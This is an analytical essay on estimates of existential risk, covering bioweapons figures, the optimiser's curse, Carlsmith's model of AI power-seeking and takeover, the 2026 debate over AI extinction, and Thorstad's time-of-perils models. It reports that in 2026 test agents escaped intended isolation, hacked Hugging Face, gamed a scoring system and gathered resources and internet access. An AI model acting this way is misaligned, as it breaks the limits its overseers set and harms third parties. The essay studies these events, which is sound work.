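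Thorstad also thinks Ord selects the most frightening details. Ord reports that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists. Thorstad quotes an expert who says the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle, which Ord doesn't mention. Ord suggests that states might build something worse as a deterrent. Thorstad replies that they already have nuclear weapons, which are much easier to aim. Ord's example of a group that wanted to destroy humanity is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Thorstad says the cult didn't want this, and that even if it had, that wouldn't show that anyone will have the means to do it.

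Thorstad's own claim that most experts reject high estimates needs more support than he gives it. One reader complained that Part 10 of the series relies on a research group at King's College London, a panel that a member of that group convened, and one other paper. Some of the experts he cites may also mean only that a catastrophic attack is unlikely soon, and someone worried about the technology of 2085 could agree with that.

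### Three calculations of the risk from biological weapons

Ord doesn't derive his 1 in 30 estimate from a calculation. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) calculate three estimates, which they describe as initial guesses. They needed a probability to work out whether preventing an existential biological catastrophe would be good value for money.

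| Method | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| Survey of experts | 0.05% to 2% |
| Extrapolation from smaller attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% |
| Risk assessment of laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |

The highest figure is 12,500 times the lowest, and Ord's 1 in 30, or 3.3%, is higher than all of them.

**The 2008 Oxford survey** asked directly about extinction, but nobody had tested or trained the participants' ability to judge probabilities. The bottom of the range, 0.05%, is their estimate for a natural pandemic. Their only estimate for an engineered one was 2%, so the range doesn't show how uncertain they were about that risk.

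**The extrapolation** uses the pattern in which more deadly attacks are rarer. Earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism found that the share of attacks killing more than N people is roughly N^(−0.5). For an attack that kills more than five billion people, this gives

(5 billion)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack on this scale would eventually lead to extinction, for example because society broke down. This gives a risk of 1.4 × 10^−6 a year, or about 0.014% a century. They repeat the calculation for wars, using an exponent of −0.41, one new war every two years, and a 10% chance that biological weapons would cause the deaths in the very worst wars, and get about 0.005% a century.

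Because the extrapolation covers such a distance, changing the exponent from −0.5 to −1 would make the estimate for terrorism about 70,000 times lower. With −0.5, the method gives about 7 in 100,000 over fifty years, compared with the 3 in a billion that titotal got from terrorist attacks of all kinds. The formula also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use to estimate the frequency caused any deaths. Counting only that one would make the result about 40 times lower.

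**The laboratory calculation** starts from the US government's risk assessment, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance each year that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie double this to include deliberate misuse, then multiply by four, assuming that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States. This gives a 0.016% to 0.8% chance of a pandemic each year. They assume that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe.

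They admit that this last number is "somewhat arbitrary", although they believe it is very conservative. The result depends as much on this guess as on the detailed study behind the rest of the calculation. If one pandemic in 100 were existential, the risk per century would be 0.016% to 0.8%. If it were one in a million, the risk would be a hundred times lower than the figures in the table.

In Part 12 of his series, Thorstad argued that Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave little credible support even for their lower estimates. That seems right if we read the estimates as measurements. But the estimates are still more useful than a number given without its assumptions, because readers can see which assumption they disagree with and calculate how much it changes the result.

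### New technology and secret evidence

Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that their historical calculations shouldn't reassure anyone. They expect the main danger to come from future technology that makes advanced weapons far easier to build, and past attacks and accidents can't reflect that. One of Thorstad's readers argued similarly that if amateur biology becomes dangerous by 2085, there can't be any direct evidence of it yet.

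This is a good reason not to treat the lowest figures as upper limits, but it doesn't provide a higher number. Vaccines, detection and protective equipment will improve too, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that such advances could lower the risk by many orders of magnitude. They chose not to add an allowance for new technology because it would depend on much more contentious arguments. The only estimate they mention is Rees's 50%, which they misreport as a probability of extinction.

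Researchers might be able to test part of the argument by checking how the number of laboratory accidents has changed as DNA sequencing has become cheaper, then projecting the trend forwards, as another of Thorstad's readers suggested. There is less evidence about attacks planned with the help of AI. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* says the warnings of catastrophe rest on limited evidence and theoretical problems, since no such attack has happened on the scale people fear.

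Some people who worry about engineered pandemics say they can't publish their best arguments, because a detailed account of the danger might help somebody cause it. They call this an information hazard. In *David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's podcast Bio(un)ethical, Thorstad said that effective altruists gave him this answer when he pressed them for a detailed argument. He said he asked a high-ranking one why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no response.

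The concern is legitimate, and withholding an argument doesn't make it a bad one. But readers who can't see it have to rely on the judgement of people who can, and those people may already agree with each other. Biologists with security clearance, including some sceptics, could review the argument privately and publish only their probabilities. If the sceptics raised theirs a lot, outsiders would have some evidence for the argument without seeing dangerous details.

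### The optimiser's curse

The highest of several uncertain estimates is probably too high, even if the estimates have no upward bias. This is called the optimiser's curse, and it happens because an overestimated threat is more likely to rank first than an underestimated one.

Suppose ten threats each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending humanity this century. An analyst estimates each risk separately, and each estimate is typically off by about a factor of ten, as likely too low as too high. The highest of the ten estimates will typically be about 1 in 300, more than 30 times the true risk. A reader who sees only the ranking will think the top threat deserves the most attention, although all ten are equally dangerous.

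titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, simulates a much larger version. The simulated analyst compares 100 threats, most of them very unlikely, and often makes errors of a factor of 100 or more. The top threat typically appears to have a probability of about 1%, when the true figure is around one in a million. The median exaggeration is a factor of more than 50,000. With only ten threats, it falls to about 1,000.

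These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. One commenter pointed out that the true risks in the simulation span only about two orders of magnitude, while the errors span eight, so the ranking is mostly noise. Another objected that titotal's assumptions nearly rule out large risks, and that his analyst never updates on evidence about a particular threat. titotal agrees that the argument is most likely to go wrong in his distribution of true risks. When he made the true risks more varied and the errors smaller, the median exaggeration fell to a factor of just over 100.

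His assumption of large errors is easier to defend. titotal reports that AI experts surveyed about the chance of extinction within five years gave answers ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

The usual correction is to move each estimate towards a prior, which is what we would have believed about that kind of threat before estimating it. This is called shrinkage. Because the errors here are multiplicative, the calculation uses powers of ten:

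corrected estimate = prior + w × (estimate − prior)

w = (spread of true risks)² ÷ [(spread of true risks)² + (typical error)²]

The weight w is the share of the gap between the prior and the estimate that we should believe. Suppose the prior is 1 in 10,000 and the estimate is 1 in 100, which are −4 and −2 as powers of ten. If the true risks and the errors both typically vary by a factor of ten, both spreads equal 1, so w is 1/2:

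−4 + 1/2 × (−2 + 4) = −3

The correction lowers the estimate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. The table shows how the original estimate changes under other assumptions.

| Prior | Typical variation in true risks | Typical error | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | factor of 10 | factor of 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | factor of 10 | factor of 2 | 1 in 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | factor of 10 | factor of 100 | 1 in 4,000 |
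| 1 in 10,000 | factor of 100 | factor of 10 | 1 in 250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | factor of 10 | factor of 10 | 1 in 320 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | factor of 10 | factor of 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

The correction is small when the errors are small compared with the real differences between threats, so it barely affects an estimate of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. It is also small when the prior is close to the estimate. If the prior and the spreads are right, shrinkage deals with the whole problem, and there is no need to lower the top estimate again because it ranked highest.

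The corrected figures are medians. In the first row, the remaining uncertainty makes the mean about 1 in 270, so the curse reduces the expected value of preventing the threat by less than it reduces the median, which falls tenfold.

The last two rows of the table differ only in the prior, but their results differ by a factor of more than 30. An analyst comparing medical treatments can take a prior from earlier trials, but nobody has a list of true extinction risks, so a sceptic can choose a low prior and a worried person a high one. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. When they asked what makes a claim extraordinary, he said he just meant implausible, which mostly comes "back to priors". The optimiser's curse is a good reason to lower the highest estimates, but how far to lower them depends on the prior, which people already disagree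 about.

The curse also makes the threats we know least about look more dangerous relative to the others. titotal ran a version with 50 well-studied threats and 50 speculative ones, which were equally dangerous on average but harder to estimate. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one but was actually only a quarter as dangerous. Ord's table has a similar pattern, with engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers near the top and asteroids near the bottom. The curse could explain that pattern, but it could also be that new technology really is more dangerous than nature.

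## The estimate for artificial intelligence and the dispute over it

Artificial intelligence has the highest estimate in Ord's table, 1 in 10, which he got by multiplying two guesses. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split a similar question into six steps and gave a probability for each, so a reader who rejects his answer can say which step they dispute.

### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power nobody meant them to have and permanently take control from humanity. The systems he considers outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see how power would help them. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

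| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
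| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%. In 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he doesn't seem to have published new values for the six steps, so readers can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about.

Carlsmith's 5% covers only one kind of AI catastrophe. It leaves out cases in which people use AI to seize power, for example, so someone who accepts all six numbers should put the total risk from AI somewhat higher. Without the first step, the product is 7.9%, while Ord gives a 20% chance that humanity loses control if it builds something more intelligent than itself. Ord's estimate covers about fifty more years, but the two still seem to disagree more about what happens after people build such systems than about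 whether they will build them.

Because the six probabilities are multiplied together, small changes to each one can greatly change the result. If all six steps had a probability of 60%, the result would be 4.7%, while at 80% it would be 26%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

### Whether splitting the question misleads

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give an answer that is too low. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His standard example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of clearing each hurdle gave Trump about a 2% chance of winning the nomination, which he went on to win. Soares made the same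 criticism in his review of Carlsmith's report.

The error arises partly because people don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than it first seemed. Similarly, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage in pursuit of power, people's safeguards have failed badly, and 40% may be too low for the next step. People also hesitate to write 97% even when they are nearly sure, and six slight underestimates can make the product much too low. A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

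Soares prefers to ask what would have to go right. If survival also depends on six things, each with an 80% chance, humanity has only a 26% chance of surviving. This shows how much the framing affects the estimate, but to justify his framing, Soares would have to show that survival needs all six.

The opposite criticism is that a detailed story makes every step in it seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Those asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked about a break alone. This was a mistake, because a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break with or without one. The AI researchers who gave higher answers when the question named loss of control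 made a similar mistake.

Both criticisms could be correct, because the story could raise the probability given to each premise while multiplying those probabilities lowers the product. Carlsmith regrouped his argument into three premises and again got about 5%. But he doubted that this removed much of the bias, because he was so used to thinking in six steps.

A survey by Alex Bates, reported in his prize competition essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, gives slightly better evidence. Bates asked 42 people interested in AI risk for their probabilities at six steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds human-level AI. He also asked them directly for the chance that out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe. The average direct answer was 23.2%, while multiplying the average answers for the six steps gave 18.7%. For the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%.

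Splitting the question into steps lowered the answer, as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, but by a fifth to a quarter, far less than a factor of ten. But the same people answered both kinds of question and may have tried to be consistent. A better test would randomly give some people the steps and others the whole question.

### Why Bates got 1.6%

Bates's main result is much lower than either of those figures. He thinks the usual calculation hides how uncertain each step is, and he borrows a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used to estimate the chance that humanity is alone in the universe. He picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the results is 1.6%, and just over half of them are below 3%.

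A smaller example shows why. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and each step's true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The average for each is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But there are four equally likely combinations:

90% × 90% = 81%

90% × 10% = 9%

10% × 90% = 9%

10% × 10% = 1%

In three of the four cases the risk is below 10%. A single low factor is enough to make the product low, and the other factors can't offset it because none can exceed 100%. The median and the geometric mean are both 9%, but the one dangerous case raises the mean to 25%.

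Bates concludes that the actual risk is "almost an order of magnitude less than most experts think it is". That doesn't follow, because the mean of his simulations is around 15%, and expected value depends on the mean. Bates partly accepts this. He says the 1.6% may not be the right odds for a bet, and that most measures against AI risk that were worthwhile before his essay still are.

Bates's method shows that the typical case can be much safer than the average, so finding out which case is real would be very valuable. But this conclusion depends on treating 42 people's opinions as a list of possible worlds. He calls his headline figure a statement of what people interested in AI believe, so it is only as good as their judgement.

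He also warns that the method fails if the steps are correlated. Someone who thinks AI is hard to align may also think it is hard to stop, but picking each answer from a different person removes that correlation. In the example, if the two steps are always both 10% or both 90%, the risk is 1% half the time and 81% the other half. The geometric mean is still 9%, but the arithmetic mean rises from 25% to 41%.

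When Bates merged his six steps into four, the very lowest results, around one in a million, disappeared, but the geometric mean hardly changed. He was testing the objection that anyone could push the geometric mean towards zero by inventing more uncertain steps.

The experts gave a 75.9% probability that misaligned AI would go on to disempower almost everyone, compared with 57.0% for the whole sample. This step accounts for nearly all the difference between their totals, and it is at the centre of a public argument that began in September 2026.

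### What the two Anthropic researchers said

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after about three years training models there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting what his colleagues thought was possible, and gave no probability.

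Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Read literally, that means by September 2036. NDTV's *Can AI Kill All Humans Within Next Decade?* notes that this was his own estimate, not the company's. In a follow-up post, Hubinger said the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence emerging from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

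Some reports, including Mint's *How would AI actually kill us all?*, kept the two statements apart. Others combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date. The Irish Times reported that a "whistleblower" at Anthropic had forecast a more than 10% chance of everyone being dead by the next football World Cup, in 2030. Shendruk (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, but a few lines later describes his figure as the chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030".

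The change makes the claim much stronger. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, the risk through the end of 2030 would be only about 4.4%. Hubinger is worried about systems that don't exist yet, so he would presumably assign even less of the risk to the early years.

His actual estimate is still very high compared with most of those in earlier sections, since it covers only ten years. He didn't break it down, but Carlsmith's table shows what someone would need to believe to reach it. If the systems were certain to exist in time, Carlsmith's 5% would rise only to 7.9%. Raising the probability of the third step from 40% to 60% as well would bring it to about 12%. Hubinger wrote that nobody at Anthropic yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence, which is a reason to raise that probability. But the other steps would also have to happen by 2036 instead of 2070.

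Shendruk calls such figures "a hunch with a percent sign", which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Some critics also distrust the motive behind them. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the prospect of AI destroying humanity as a story the industry has imposed. But Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the AI companies, thinks many people inside them believe what they say, though he disagrees with them.

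### Marcus on the missing step

Marcus (2026) wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* after Coxon told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus doesn't think that machines are trying to take over, or will be any time soon, though he expects superintelligence eventually. His main argument is that even a superintelligence with a motive to kill everyone would need a way to do it. He says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction deal with this properly. In his view, they underestimate people and know almost nothing about how wars work. He considers Yudkowsky and Soares's book the best attempt so far, but finds its account of how AI would kill everyone unconvincing.

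Research at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, gives this argument some support. According to the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), Michael Vermeer and his RAND colleagues studied extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. They concluded that an actor would have to overcome significant constraints to cause extinction by any of these means, but they couldn't rule it out. Vermeer says that forecasts of extinction from AI are better understood as "prophecies", because each depends on assumptions nobody can test.

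Yudkowsky's usual answer is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands an exact plan. But chess has fixed rules, and both players start with the same pieces. An AI system would start with no army or factories, and would depend on power stations that people run. The analogy also assumes that intelligence matters as much in war as it does in chess, which Marcus disputes.

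His argument works best against the 2030 date he was answering, because by then somebody would have to build a superintelligence, lose control of it, and fail to stop it from acquiring the physical means to reach everyone on Earth. It is weaker against Carlsmith, whose fifth step requires permanent disempowerment rather than death. A system that people came to depend on and could no longer overrule might permanently take away humanity's control of its future without a war.

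Critics also cite a case where scientists did find an answer. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recalls that in 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose heat faster than the reactions could produce it, and the first test went ahead three years later. The article asks people who warn about AI to show similar discipline. But the people building the bomb had to show that it was safe before they set it off. Nobody can yet do such a calculation for superintelligence, and the example gives no reason to find that reassuring.

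### Pinker, Alexander and Gowers

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to an earlier part of the argument. He thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that real systems are good at some problems and bad at others, and that they can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

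Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Pinker in an open letter. He says that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he needs to assume only that later models will keep improving until they pass humans. He cites research in which a single general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on a benchmark, across subjects from grammar to software engineering. He compares Pinker's objection to saying that no machine can be bigger than a person because objects can be tall, wide or heavy, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person by any ordinary measure. He adds that Pinker doubted each generation of models would improve much, and was repeatedly wrong.

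Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI can become more capable across the board. Pinker's record on AI progress also deserves some weight, though in the 2022 tournament accuracy on short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-run risk. But rising benchmark scores are much less relevant to Pinker's point about experiments. A system that could design a new pathogen in an afternoon might still need months of laboratory work to find out whether the pathogen spreads. That could slow a takeover and give people time to notice, but it wouldn't make one impossible, since humans also had to learn by trial and error and still came to dominate every other large animal.

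Even if Alexander is right, he has mainly supported Carlsmith's first step. Someone could agree that AI will surpass humans at everything and still think it will be easy to align.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers is less certain than any of them. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) says he had worried more about climate change, but agreed to advise a new institute that applies mathematics to AI safety because the stakes are high and he doesn't know how worried to be. He says he is too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

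Gowers sorts the arguments into layers, starting with the objections that first come to mind, then the standard replies, then the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025 his main objection was that AI would need desires before it could want to kill us. He now places his arguments from that time in the first layer. That seems right for this objection, because the danger comes from what a system does, and a chess program can keep making moves that beat you without having any desires.

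His reason for acting depends on a calculation. If mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he writes, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points:

8.2 billion × 0.001 = 8.2 million

If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, and that risk is 10%, the figure falls to 820,000. Either figure would justify a lot of mathematical work, but Gowers gives no evidence that the institute could reduce the risk by that much. He assumes the size of the effect, as Greaves and MacAskill did for their AI grants. He does establish that someone who doesn't know whether the risk is large has a good reason to study it, but this is not a reason to believe that it is large.

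### Where the two sides disagree

Marcus, Pinker and Alexander all regard extinction as terrible, but disagree about what advanced AI would be able to do. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger sample. The researchers used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk in more than 9,000 pairs, and looked for the disagreements that led to the others.

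| Type of disagreement | Share of root disagreements about existential risk |
|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |

Most of the small remainder concerned definitions. In one pair, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agreed about the current state of the technology. LeCun expected AI's abilities to grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and thought that many good AI systems could keep a bad one in check. Yampolskiy thought that systems would keep modifying themselves and that there would be no second chance after a failure.

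The guests of one podcast are not a random sample of experts, and the 9,000 pairs reuse the same 193 conclusions many times. Language models also did the sorting, although human reviewers who checked a sample of the extracted arguments found no invented content. The result still agrees with that of the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, which used a different method.

Koçak and colleagues are hopeful that research and critical tests can narrow disagreements about causes. With AI, though, the decisive test may require a system that nobody has built yet. Until one exists, people have to learn what they can from the failures of weaker systems.

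### What the 2026 incidents are evidence of

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked.

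*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes groups of agents that cooperated over the summer to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access. The Los Angeles Times column argues that the agents were still under human control, and that their developers had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention. People did set up the tests and ask the agents to hack. But it was not until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack of 11–13 July, that OpenAI concluded its own agents had probably carried it out. A company that goes a week without knowing what its agents are doing isn't controlling them in any useful sense.

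*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises as simpler claims, including that some AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones, that some will seek power to achieve them, and that this will permanently disempower humanity. The July attack supports the first of these claims, since the agents pursued a score by means that nobody intended. It gives some support to the second, because they gained access they weren't supposed to have, although only to help with a test. It provides almost no evidence of permanent disempowerment, since the agents caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage and people could still shut them down.

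The more surprising the attack would be if alignment were easy, the more it should change someone's estimate. If incidents like this are twice as likely when Carlsmith's third step is true as when it is false, the attack doubles the odds of that step. Its probability rises from 40% to 57%, and the final product rises from 5.1% to 7.3%. Someone who expected hacking agents to misbehave whether or not alignment is easy should change their estimate less. Such incidents might also lower the probability of the fifth step, if they frighten companies and governments into acting early.

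The incidents also don't settle the crux from the adversarial collaboration about whether AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The agents of 2026 did acquire resources, but Yudkowsky and colleagues themselves describe groups of agents that were wiped out and had to start again, which is poor evidence that AI could avoid being shut down.

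## How repeated risk limits the value of one century's safety

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argues that reducing existential risk can be less important if the risk this century is 1 in 6, as Ord estimates, than if it is 1 in 600, though people who believe high estimates usually conclude the opposite. If humanity will face the same danger in every later century, preventing a catastrophe in this one probably gains only a few more centuries. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully and that we should maximise expected value, so longtermists can't dismiss his objection as a difference in ethics.

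### What surviving this century is worth

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) takes his basic model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century has the same period risk, r, which is the chance of a catastrophe in that century if humanity has lasted until then. A catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value comes after it.

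The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i. The expected value of the whole future is therefore

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the future is worth only 4v, the same as four centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f but doesn't affect later risks. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through it secures the value of this century and of the expected future after it:

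v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

The gain is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival secures:

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same however high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and removing it entirely is worth no more than one century. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but the future that the action secures is shorter in the same proportion.

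A high estimate of the risk weakens the case for acting even more if we compare cuts of equal percentage points instead of equal proportions. This may seem fairer, since halving a 20% risk might be harder than halving a 2% risk. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.05v if the risk is 20% and 0.5v if it is 2%.

Bostrom values a 10^-8 cut in risk at a hundred million lives, but the same formula reduces that to 50. With his billion people per century and a constant risk of 20% per century, surviving this century secures an expected 5 billion lives instead of 10^16.

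A single century is still worth a great deal. If ten billion people are alive at a time, a century contains 10^12 years of life, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 10^11 years. In comments on Thorstad's paper, Ord says that lasting high risk reduces the benefit of acting from "overwhelming" to just "large". Thorstad's limit is mainly a problem for the claim that even tiny reductions in risk outweigh everything else. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size would be worth one year of life, and helping a few people out of poverty might do more good.

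Future centuries might also have more people or better lives, which would make them worth more than this one. Thorstad calculates how much a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth if the value of later centuries grows.

| Value of the Nth century | Constant risk of 20% | Constant risk of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| N × v | 0.5v | 50v |
| N² × v | 4.5v | 49,950v |
| N³ × v | 60.5v | about 75 million v |

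The last row could describe people settling space at a steady speed in every direction. Growth makes reducing risk more valuable in both columns, but far more so when the risk is low. Lasting reductions don't help much at high risk either. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk from 20% to 18% in every future century is worth only five-ninths of one century's value.

These results are also a problem for critics, because lowering the risk estimates can make reducing risk more valuable. Someone persuaded by Thorstad's criticisms to lower their estimate from 20% to 0.2% should value a 10% cut about 11,000 times more highly under quadratic growth (the third row). Thorstad recognises this, and says many people in the debate may have been "arguing on behalf of their opponents". Ord had already made much the same point in *The Precipice*.

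### If the danger lasts only a few centuries

The result changes if the danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan, risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Let N be the number of dangerous centuries, including this one, and s the risk per century afterwards. If humanity survives the dangerous centuries, its future from then on is worth v(1 − s)/s.

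To reach safety, humanity has to survive this century and the N − 1 dangerous ones after it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is therefore worth

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s + f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N]

The first term is the better chance of reaching the safe period, and the second is the extra value expected during the dangerous one. Suppose that r is 20%, f is 10% and s is 0.01%, and that the danger lasts three centuries:

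0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8² × 9,999v ≈ 128v

0.1 × (1 − 0.8³) × v ≈ 0.05v

The action is worth about 128 centuries. But if the danger lasts fifty centuries, the chance of surviving the other 49 is only about 1 in 56,000, so the first term shrinks to 0.004v and the total is about 0.1v.

| Length of the danger | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
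| 3 centuries | 1.3v | 13v | 128v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares humanity facing repeated risk to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend and a long life will probably follow, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

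A high risk estimate supports acting if the period of danger is short enough. If the danger lasts three centuries and risk then falls to 0.01%, a 10% cut in the present risk is worth 128v when that risk is 20%, but only 19v when it is 2%. So the argument depends much more on how soon and how far risk will fall than on how high it is now.

Getting 128v requires the risk to fall 2,000-fold within three centuries. Thorstad points out that people who give high estimates usually attribute the risk to increasingly powerful technology. Technology will presumably become more powerful still, so their reasoning might imply that the risk will rise.

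### What might end the danger

**Space settlement** would protect humanity from disasters that strike one planet, such as asteroid impacts. But natural risks are such a small part of Ord's total that removing them would hardly change it. Thorstad doubts that colonists on Mars could hold out against a superintelligence that had taken over Earth, or keep out a pathogen designed to kill everyone. Settlements many light-years apart would have more warning, but building them would take millennia.

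Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that humans, like other species, are more likely to survive if they live in many places. This is a good argument about nuclear war, which might never reach a distant colony, but a much weaker one about AI, which accounts for most of Ord's total risk estimate. Some writers think that settling space would increase the risk, for example by causing wars.

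Sagan's answer was **wisdom**. He thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad complains that neither explains why this should happen soon or how it would reduce the risk so much. He notes that a country with 5% of the world's population has only a twentieth of the world's people to protect, so a united world would have at most twenty times as much reason to act as that country. This stronger motive might reduce the risk by more or less than twentyfold, but nobody has shown how it would reduce it 2,000-fold.

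**Wealth** might help, because rich people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. In a 2020 economic model, Leopold Aschenbrenner showed that under certain conditions a society that allocated its resources optimally would spend enough on safety to push the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils. But the model treats consumption as the source of risk, while most people who give high estimates fear new technology. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a method for deflecting asteroids from the Earth could be used to send one towards it. And real countries don't spend optimally, because each would prefer the others to pay for protection that benefits everyone.

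**AI** might end the danger by giving one system, or whoever controls it, the power to suppress every other threat. In a forum version of his argument, Thorstad concludes that the arguments for a time of perils that don't rely on AI are too weak. He leaves the AI argument out of the journal article because it raises too many separate questions. This is a large omission, since many of the people he is answering expect advanced AI this century and think it will decide humanity's future.

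But their version only works if somebody builds such a system safely, and it then stays safe and keeps its power over any rivals for millions of years. And if whoever controlled it became a tyrant, nobody could remove them.

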